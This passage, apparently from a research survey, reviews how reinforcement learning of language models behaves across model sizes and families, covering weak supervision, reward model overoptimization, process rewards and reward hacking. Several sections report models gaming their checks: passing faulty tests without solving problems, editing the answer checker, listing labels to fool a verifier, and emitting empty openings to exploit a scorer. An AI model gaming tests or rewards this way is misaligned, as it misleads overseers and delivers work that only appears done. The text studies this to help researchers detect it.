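*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the most systematic comparison between model families. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 7B and Llama instruct models of 3B and 8B on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, with training sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so that every model had something to learn from. Each run had 496 updates.

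They counted a run as levelled off at the first step where its training reward reached 99% of its highest value. The table shows that step for runs on eight problems, with the gains up to that point. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 difficult science questions.

| Training subject | Model | Levelled off at step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
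| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |

(An appendix to the paper gives 42.6 points instead of 32.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

Llama mastered its eight training problems first and improved least on other problems. Rahman and colleagues infer that it memorised the eight, while the Qwen models spent longer learning something that carried over to other problems. Once their scores on the training problems levelled off, the models improved little more on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues found that test scores kept rising long after their model mastered its single training problem, but mostly when they added a term to the training objective that encourages varied answers. Rahman and colleagues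 left that term out.

Training on eight science problems raised Qwen's MATH-500 score almost as much as training on eight mathematics problems, so most of the improvement can't have come from the mathematics in the training set. The gains may instead come from learning to finish an answer and put it where the checker can read it, which can help a base model a lot. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had less to gain this way because it had already had extensive instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's pass@16 on MATH-500 rose by only 2.6 points, against 29.7 for a single attempt, so it was mostly becoming more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

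Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully, whereas the size of the training set made little difference to Qwen on mathematics. The pattern was similar at 7B and 8B. The 8B Llama carried more of its learning over to other subjects than the 3B one, but it still levelled off sooner than Qwen and still depended on the amount of data. Qwen lost some of its advantage on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. On these puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at step 150 and Llama-3.1-8B at step 29.

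The researchers also replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the reference answers wrong as with all of them correct. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong answers on mathematics and science, but Llama got worse on those subjects when 50% or more were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong answers as with correct ones, which is consistent with memorisation.

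The two rewards that the models generated for themselves, majority vote of 16 answers and self-certainty, worked worst. Self-certainty is higher when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then learned to answer every question with 0, which made the vote unanimous. In one case it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. Training on self-certainty eventually collapsed in every model.

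### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama leveled off early even though its answers stayed more varied than Qwen's. On mathematics, Llama lacked reasoning that led to its answers.

To measure this, they asked a language model to judge whether the written steps in each response were enough to justify the final answer and were consistent with it. Their faithfulness score is the share of correct answers that pass. Llama scored much lower than Qwen on mathematics. The judge agreed fairly well with two other models (kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

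Faithfulness did not separate the models as well in the other subjects. They all scored high on science, and Llama and Qwen were about equal on graph puzzles. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined the two measures by counting variety only among faithful answers, which ranked the best learner first in all three subjects. The combined measure is reasonable, but they chose it after seeing where faithfulness alone failed, and the evidence for it comes from eight prompts per dataset. It needs to be tested on models they haven't yet studied.

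Low scores aren't limited to Llama either. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to find the longest increasing run of values in a table, skipping rows where necessary, but was rewarded only for getting the length right. After training, its majority answer gave the right length for 58% of problems and the right rows for about 8%. A simple statistical model could predict most of the variation in its answers from surface features of the table, so Qwen had probably learned a good way to estimate the length without solving the problem.

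### Making Llama behave more like Qwen

Llama and Qwen differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which differences matter. Rahman and colleagues therefore modified a single Llama model, the 3B base version, without changing its size. They trained some copies on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned every copy on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, using either long worked reasoning or only the final written solution. They then ran reinforcement learning with eight problems, with majority voting, and with 70% of the labels wrong.

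| Preparation | Eight problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Worked reasoning | modest gain | modest gain | no gain |
| Mathematical text, then final solutions | no gain | no gain | modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then worked reasoning | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

Training on extra mathematical text helped little without examples of reasoning, even though the text accounted for nearly all of the added computation. Training on both produced a Llama model that took longer to level off, reasoned more faithfully and improved under all three kinds of weak training signal.

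This is the best evidence that Llama's earlier failures came from its preparation and not from its size or design. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness made the difference, because the worked examples also taught the model to write much longer answers. Meta's own instruct version made no progress here with eight problems, though it had gained 10.8 points in the earlier experiments. The later runs allowed answers four times as long, which may have contributed to this discrepancy.

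### Why a second family is a better test than a larger Qwen

Pretraining changed the outcome in three comparisons between models of the same size: OLMo before and after mid-training, Llama-3.2-3B with and without the added preparation, and Qwen2.5-1.5B against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which took almost twice as long to level off. Changing size within a model family had less effect. Random rewards worked more slowly on Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5B than at 7B, and the 8B Llama had much the same difficulties as the 3B. Differences in pretraining therefore seem to explain most of the failures to transfer in this range. Few of these experiments went beyond 8B, so size could matter more at 32B or 72B.

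A larger model from the same family is a poor check on such results, because it has probably seen the same test problems and may have picked up the same habits. A gain that depends on either could appear at 1.5B, 7B and 72B, and the finding would look robust when it was only repeating one fact about Qwen's data. A 3B Llama is less likely to share the cause, and training it costs far less than training a 72B Qwen. (Tan and colleagues' scaling law passed this check in its general form, though not in its constants.)

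A new method's failure on Llama is harder to interpret than its success. The method may only bring out something peculiar to Qwen, or it may be sound but Llama lacks the skills to benefit from it. Also training the Qwen model with random rewards helps to distinguish these explanations. If random rewards do nearly as well as the new method, the method's signal adds little.

Newly generated test problems are another easy safeguard, and Wu and colleagues recommend using both uncontaminated tests and several model families. A newer Qwen model doesn't count as a second family for this purpose, because Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

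## Learned reward models and their errors at different sizes

A learned reward model is a second neural network, with its own size and training data. A result from a small model can therefore fail to hold in a new experiment because the policy is larger or because the reward model is different. With a larger reward model, the policy usually improves for longer before further training makes it worse. The effect of enlarging only the policy is less clear, and the few experiments on it have had conflicting results.

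### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, gives the standard loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to prompt x:

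$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the preferred answer is better. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, that probability is 73%, and training raises it. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. For mathematics, developers can instead train the network to predict whether an answer is correct, or whether each step is.

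A policy trained on a learned reward model's scores usually gets better at first, because high scores mostly coincided with good answers in the reward model's training data. Longer training can produce answers unlike that data, and superficial features can then dominate the score (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

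Independent noise in the scores can't explain a decline in true quality as scores rise. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, quality then rises half as much as the score, so it never falls. When quality does fall, the relation between score and quality must have changed.

### The formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

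Measuring true quality with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6B reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a 1.2B GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which followed

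$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become.) The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the turning point at

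$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The table compares this with a slightly better scorer, with β = 1/3.

| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 55 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 148 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

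Lowering β by a sixth nearly triples the distance that the policy can move before it gets worse, yet the two runs look almost the same at the start. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A short experiment would therefore have shown little advantage for a larger reward model.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived that, with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the possible improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would then raise the limit set by the data by only about 25%. Their experiments used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and the formula fitted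 well at all three proxy sizes. But they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed 4B model, so they didn't test whether the formula holds under reinforcement learning or for other policy sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the older formula also fits DPO-type training, which has no separate reward model. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length. The policy's training set also matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the policy learned to exploit its judge sooner when trained on a random fifth of the problems.

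### One scorer, several policies

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. They call for more work on the effect of policy size, since two sizes can't establish a trend.

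Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in much newer models. They trained 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 policies on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from different companies rechecked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 points at every policy size.

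The checker's quality mattered far more. When GPT-OSS-120B checked the 7B policy's answers, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the 7B policy trained with the weaker checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger checker was still improving.

The result is different at smaller sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B to write stories. A 4B judge picked the better of two stories, and a separate 32B model trained on Reddit votes provided the gold ratings. The table shows when those ratings peaked with a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

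| Policy | Step at which the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end of the run (about 460) |
| 1.7B | near the end of the run (about 460) |
| 4B | about 320 |
| 8B | about 130 |

Between steps 320 and 460 of a 4B run, the judge's rating of the policy kept rising while its gold rating fell by about 300 Elo points. With that gap, the gold model would rate the step-320 policy's story above the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time. A team that trained only the two smaller policies would have concluded that 460 steps were safe.

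However, this early peak depended on the kind of judge. With a 4B judge that gave only a verdict, the 4B policy peaked at step 420 and the 8B policy at step 450. Each setting had only one run, and the gold model also makes errors, since it agreed with the Reddit votes only 79% of the time.

The conflict with Gao and colleagues may also be partly due to different units. They measured the peak by KL divergence, while the story-writing results are in training steps. An 8B policy that moves further with each step would peak sooner in steps but perhaps not in KL, though Gao and colleagues' 6B policy moved less per step than their 1.2B one. Raychev and colleagues' KL records are too incomplete to settle this.

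Two other comparisons suggest that larger policies are safer, though neither is as well controlled. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about images, the rate of reward hacking fell as the policy grew but was still 11.9% at 32B with the better of two reward designs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained Pythia policies of 1B and 6.9B against 1B reward models. Under the same judge, the 1B policy trained with Dr. GRPO won 29% of comparisons and the 6.9B policy won 87%. But the two policies had different reward models, whose training data had been labelled by different models.

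No published experiment appears to hold a learned reward model fixed on mathematics while varying the policy from about 1B to 32B parameters or more. The closest is a study of process rewards that used the same 7B scorer for 1.5B and 7B policies.

### Process rewards and the sum over steps

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to score solution steps, using PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked whether each step was correct. They then trained three Qwen policies on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their method, PURE, changes how step rewards are combined.

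Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding up the rewards from that step onwards. PURE uses the lowest of those rewards instead, and gives a value of zero to any step after the worst one. Here is an invented solution with an error in its third step.

| Step | Process reward | Value with the sum | Value with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
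| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step has a positive value, because a good step follows it. The sum also rewards padding, since one more correct but needless step with a reward of 0.8 would raise the value of every step before it by 0.8, but would leave the minimum unchanged. PURE approximates the minimum by weighting each reward by exp(−r/T), with a low temperature T of 0.1, and then summing as usual, so the rest of the training code can stay as it is.

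When the rewards for the reasoning steps were summed, training of the 7B mathematics policy collapsed at training step 25. The scorer gave higher rewards to reasoning steps that discussed the problem than to those that tried to solve it, so the policy learned to write the discussion and leave out the solution. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

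Cheng and colleagues also found two failures at the other extreme. One baseline calculation penalised answers with many steps, and the policy learned to put everything in one very long step. In other runs, the policy stopped answering the question and produced only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer gave these openings a high reward because it processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow.

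The minimum delayed this last failure but did not prevent it. When the 7B policy trained on process rewards alone, it started to exploit them at step 270. Its accuracy fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. The researchers report the same problem in every run without an answer key. Training stayed stable when they supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives average scores on the five tests, in percent.

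| Policy | Before training | Process rewards only | Answer key only | Process rewards and 10% answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |

The combination came first for all three policies, which slightly supports transfer from 1.5B to 7B, but the margins are weak evidence. The 7B mathematics model's five-point lead over training with the answer key comes almost entirely from AMC23, where it solved nine more of the 40 questions. Each score is based on one answer per question and comes from the run's best checkpoint, which excludes any damage later in the run.

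Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished answers, but that this advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. A team that picks a reward model by how well it ranks finished answers could therefore easily pick one that fails in training.

### How large should the scorer be?

A much larger model can score a 1.5B policy, but there may be no larger model to score the largest policies. A method that works because the scorer is far more capable than the policy could therefore succeed in small studies and fail with the largest policies.

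Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 27B judge to train Qwen3-1.7B. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct, without access to the answer key. The researchers used 1,024 labelled answers to adjust these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% should be correct. They ran GRPO for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems and varied only the reward.

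| Reward | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same 27B model, ordinary probability of its verdict | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with a random reward had almost no effect here, so the improvement came from the judge's reward rather than a quirk of Qwen. Training with the judge's reward matched training with the answer key to within the test's margin of error, about 1.6 points either way. It is less certain that calibration helped, because its 1.3-point lead over the ordinary readout could be chance and each reward was run only once.

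The judge did less well on 1,758 harder problems, which the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. After 50 steps on these, the policy trained with the judge scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key. The judge had become overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being right when only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the adjustment, which used problems of mixed difficulty, and suggest repeating it on about a hundred hard ones. A larger policy needs harder training problems, so this weakness might affect it more often.

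The study found no reward hacking, but its 100 steps may be too few to detect it. PURE's 7B policy would also have seemed fine at that point. Because the study used only one judge size and one policy size, it can't show whether a 1.7B policy needs a 27B judge or would have done as well with a 4B one.

*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied both sizes on long writing tasks. In its method, the scorer checks each text against a list of requirements drawn up for that task. For comparison, the same scorer also gave an overall judgement. The table shows WritingBench scores out of 100.

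| Policy | Before training | Kind of reward | 4B scorer | 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 | Overall judgement | 59.57 | 61.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 | Checklist | 71.30 | 75.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.43 | Overall judgement | 78.16 | 79.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.43 | Checklist | 81.76 | 82.56 |

With the checklist, doubling the scorer's size added 4.4 points for the small policy and 0.8 for the larger one. With overall judgements, it added about the same for both (1.7 and 1.5 points), so these results don't establish that scorer size matters less as the policy grows. The policies also come from different Qwen generations, and the 4B one started 28 points higher, with less left to gain. For both policies, the checklist worked better than overall judgements. A 4B scorer with a checklist beat an 8B scorer without one, and the 4B policy gained nine points from a scorer no larger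 than itself.

Raychev and colleagues found that a 4B policy could benefit from a much larger judge. The policy's gold rating peaked at 1,488 with a 4B verdict-only judge and at 1,719 with a 14B one. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

The judges' accuracy on stored pairs of stories poorly predicted how good a policy they would train. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight settings. Even for a single 4B reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is doubtful, because the gold model was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is close to chance.

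For reasoning models, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared 7B and 72B reward models for training the same 7B policy. Answers kept getting longer with the 7B reward model, while their length stayed much steadier with the 72B one. Accuracy on AIME25 was also about 3% higher with the 72B reward model, but that difference amounts to a single question, so the steadier length is the better evidence.

Size is a much worse guide to a reward model's reliability across model families than within one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models of 0.6B to 20B parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward model. Their average success at picking the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%, and the 20B model did worse than a 3B model from another family on most kinds of attack. Groups choosing a reward model should therefore test it against the exploits they expect rather than rely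 on its parameter count.

### A reward that barely varied at 2B

A reward can also fail by giving every answer nearly the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) reports a possible case in which this happened only in the smallest model.

Singh trained 9B and 27B Gemma-2 models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. One version of the reward added points for the morality of the action. Another added points from a large judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the quality of the moral reasoning. Singh then tested the models on ethical dilemmas, with and without instructions to adopt a ruthless character or set their principles aside. The table shows how much these instructions worsened the models' choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 2B model from earlier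 work for comparison.

| Model | Standard deviation of the reasoning reward | Worsening after reasoning reward | Worsening after action reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.04 | 0.061 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

Without moral training, the instructions worsened the 27B model's choices by 0.162, so both rewards helped it a great deal, though they also lowered its accuracy on a separate ethics test by about 11 points. At 2B, the judge's scores hardly varied and rewarding actions looked better than rewarding reasoning, but the two rewards tied at 27B. Singh suggests that small studies may underestimate rewards for reasoning, because a small model picks up moral language without changing what it does.

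That is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. The 95% intervals for the 9B and 27B models are about 0.04 to 0.06 either way, wider than any of the gaps between the two rewards. Singh credits the 2B row to Tennant and colleagues (2025) but describes their method as rewarding actions, so the source of the row's reasoning-reward result is unclear. Llama-3.1-8B, whose reward varied less than that of the 9B Gemma, did better with the reasoning reward than with the action reward.

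As with right-or-wrong rewards, a team can check before training whether scores differ within groups of answers. If they don't, the team can try a larger policy or a different scoring method. Chen and colleagues found that scores varied much more within groups when the scorer worked through a checklist than when it gave an overall judgement.

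## Exploiting faulty tests and drifting into unreadable reasoning

Reinforcement learning can have side effects that a study of small models would miss. A model may learn to pass faulty tests without solving the problem, or its written reasoning may become hard to read. In the clearest comparison across sizes, a 1.5B model rarely exploited faulty tests, while 7B and 14B models did so in about half of answers or more. But some 3B models exploit easier weaknesses, so a low rate in a small model can have several causes. There is less evidence on unreadable reasoning, and the controlled experiments on it use models no larger than 1.5B.

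### Programming problems with incomplete tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on about 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed. The researchers had left three weaknesses in these tests that let a program pass without solving the problem. They used a complete set only to measure true performance, and counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete set but less than 10% of the complete one.

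The 14B Qwen2.5-Coder model at first got better at the actual problems. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12, while its pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of its answers were hacks.

An appendix compares models of different sizes trained with the same reward and budget. It also gives a recognition score, which measures whether a model understands how an exploit works. The researchers showed each model a fixed set of programs that pass the faulty tests but fail the complete ones, and asked it whether each program was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. The score is the share of programs for which two AI judges rated all three replies highly.

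| Model size | Hack rate | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 7B | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 14B | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Base models with 7B to 8B parameters from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families all ended with hack rates between 0.45 and 0.50, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

Beigi and colleagues call the pattern across sizes threshold-like, but three sizes, with none between 1.5B and 7B, are too few to locate a threshold. They also list a 32B model among those trained but give no hack rate for it. Part of the rise from 7B to 14B may come from comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The 7B recognition score in the table matches the one reported for the base version, while the instruction-tuned 7B model scored 0.74, close to the 14B model's 0.78. The gap between 1.5B and 7B is too large to explain this way.

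### Too little ability or too little training

A team that trained only the 1.5B model would see an 8% hack rate and might decide that the tests were good enough. That would be true for the 1.5B model, but with the same tests, the 14B model lost three quarters of its peak performance on the real problems.

A small model might not exploit a weakness mainly because it is unable to, or because it has not trained for long enough to find out how. These explanations are hard to tell apart because reward can reinforce an exploit, like a correct answer to a hard problem, only after the model has written one. As an invented example, suppose a run samples 128 answers per step for 200 steps, or 25,600 in all. If one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit, the run will include two or three on average. If the rate is one in a million, the run has a 97% chance of including none, and a run ten times as long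 would still have a 77% chance.

Training time clearly mattered at 14B. The hack rate did not stay above 25% until about step 164, so a team that stopped at step 150 could have judged the 14B model free of reward hacking too. Researchers are most likely to stop training early with large models. For example, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models of 1.5B to 14B on simple grid games with identical settings, but ended two of the 14B runs before full convergence for lack of computing power.

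The recognition scores suggest that the 1.5B model lacked the ability. In the 14B run, recognition rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Checkpoints with hack rates below 5% but high recognition scores averaged a hack rate of 37% 20 steps later, while checkpoints with scores below 0.1 stayed near zero. The 1.5B model finished with a score of 0.10, so it didn't seem about to start hacking. However, this relationship comes from a 14B model, and a 1.5B model might be able to use an exploit that it can't explain. Training the 1.5B model for longer, or showing it a few exploits first, would test its ability more directly.

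A model can also retain the ability to hack when its hack rate is low. When 40% of the 14B model's answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues switched its reward to the complete tests, and the rate fell to 3%. When they switched back to the faulty tests 80 steps later, the rate rose to 25% in only 22 steps.

### Exploits that a 3B model can find

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026, *Countdown-Code*) tried showing eight models with 3B to 8B parameters some exploits first. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the problem and the program that checked the answer, so cheating took little skill.

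With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight models learned to cheat. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which ended up cheating about 60% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat, so for this pair, extrapolating from the smaller model would have wrongly predicted cheating in the larger one.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now cheated 96% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Small size alone doesn't explain the low rates, because the larger Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

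A further experiment showed that the 3B Llama was capable of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated about 80% of the time in all three cases. The 5% set included only 100 cheating solutions, fewer than in the first experiment, so their share of the data seems to matter more than their number.

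The researchers trained all the weights of the 3B and 4B models but used LoRA for the 7B and 8B models, so any difference between the sizes may partly reflect the training method. They also tested nothing below 3B. But no experiment took more than 60 hours on two A40s, so a university group could repeat the test on a 1.5B model. If that model kept cheating after seeing examples, its earlier good behaviour would have come from not finding the exploit.

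### Faults that nobody planted

Once a model finds a planted weakness, it can often exploit it on every problem. Ordinary test sets instead accept particular wrong programs on particular problems, usually because they have too few tests.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such test faults by training three models of 1B to 1.5B parameters, each from a different family. Each model trained on 250 short programming problems with either the original tests (about three per problem) or a newer set (about 105 per problem). Zhang used five seeds for each condition and fixed the main analyses in advance.

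When the Qwen model was trained with the original tests, about 15% of its rewarded programs failed the larger set. Roughly half of these were actually wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as errors in the additional tests. The share did not grow over 400 steps. On new problems, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the larger set, and a difference of more than about 0.75 points is unlikely. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the mistakes that training rewarded were mostly existing ones.

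Too little training is unlikely to explain the lack of growth. Zhang ran two of the models for 800 steps, several times as long as the 14B model took to start exploiting the planted weaknesses, and again found no growth, though the test could have missed a rise of about four points in the 1B Llama. The study did not include a larger model, and Zhang makes no claim about one. A 14B model might learn to recognise when tests check too little and write programs just to pass them, or it might simply solve more of the problems.

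It is useful to check whether the same wrong answers earn rewards across many problems, because a mistake confined to one problem gives the model little to reuse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recommends comparing these answers with what the untrained model writes.

Large models exploit flaws in tests that are less obvious than a planted weakness. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find a general rule behind a set of examples. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed the label for each example instead, and the checker accepted this. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which Helff and colleagues class as models without such training, did not do this.

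Training may explain such differences better than size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models of the same size, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on tasks that offered chances to cheat. According to the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The review does not infer a general effect of size from comparisons between different models.

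Greater capability can reduce the problem. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding models had a smaller gap between their scores on public and hidden tests, though it never reached zero. This is compatible with Beigi and colleagues' result, because they rewarded their models for exploiting the tests, whereas SpecBench compared finished models. A larger model is better at both solving the task and finding a way around it, and the reward affects which it does.

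### A null result after 60 steps

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for a shortcut in the training data instead of the tests. The study used GooseReason, a set of multiple-choice questions where the correct option is original text from a document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model could learn to pick the option that looks human-written without working out the answer. Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and another on questions reworded to hide this difference. The copy trained on the original questions did not rely on the difference more than the other copy did.

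This is weak evidence that small models don't exploit such shortcuts, and even weaker evidence for large ones. Each copy was trained once, for 60 steps, with two answers per question and its reasoning mode off. The copy trained on the original questions answered 28.3% of ordinary test questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had learned little, so the experiment had little chance of revealing a shortcut.

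The cue was also faint, as a classifier using only surface features of the text scored 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. By a rough calculation, always choosing the option that looks most human-written would give about 31% accuracy, so the reward for learning the shortcut was small. The test may also have missed the shortcut. It measured how far accuracy fell when an unaltered wrong option replaced a reworded one, but a language model had also written the unaltered option, so a preference for human text would not necessarily favour it. Xin acknowledges the short run and single seed, and concludes only that the model did not readily learn the shortcut.

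Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, show how to make a null result more convincing. GRPO failed to improve their 4B to 8B web-browsing models across six training seeds and several changes to the recipe. They then ran the same set-up on tasks where the model sometimes succeeded by chance, and the success rate rose by 22 points, which showed that the training code worked. A study of shortcuts could run a similar check by adding an obvious cue and testing whether the model learns to use it.

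### Does reward push reasoning away from ordinary language?

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it is exploiting its tests. When Beigi and colleagues' 14B model considered programs that exploited the tests, the share of cases in which its reasoning acknowledged that the program was wrong rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200. This monitoring works only while people or other models can follow the text.

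RLVR usually puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance between a model's output and human writing:

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(P_{human}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the model, x is a problem, and the KL divergence covers both the reasoning and the answer. It is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would write.

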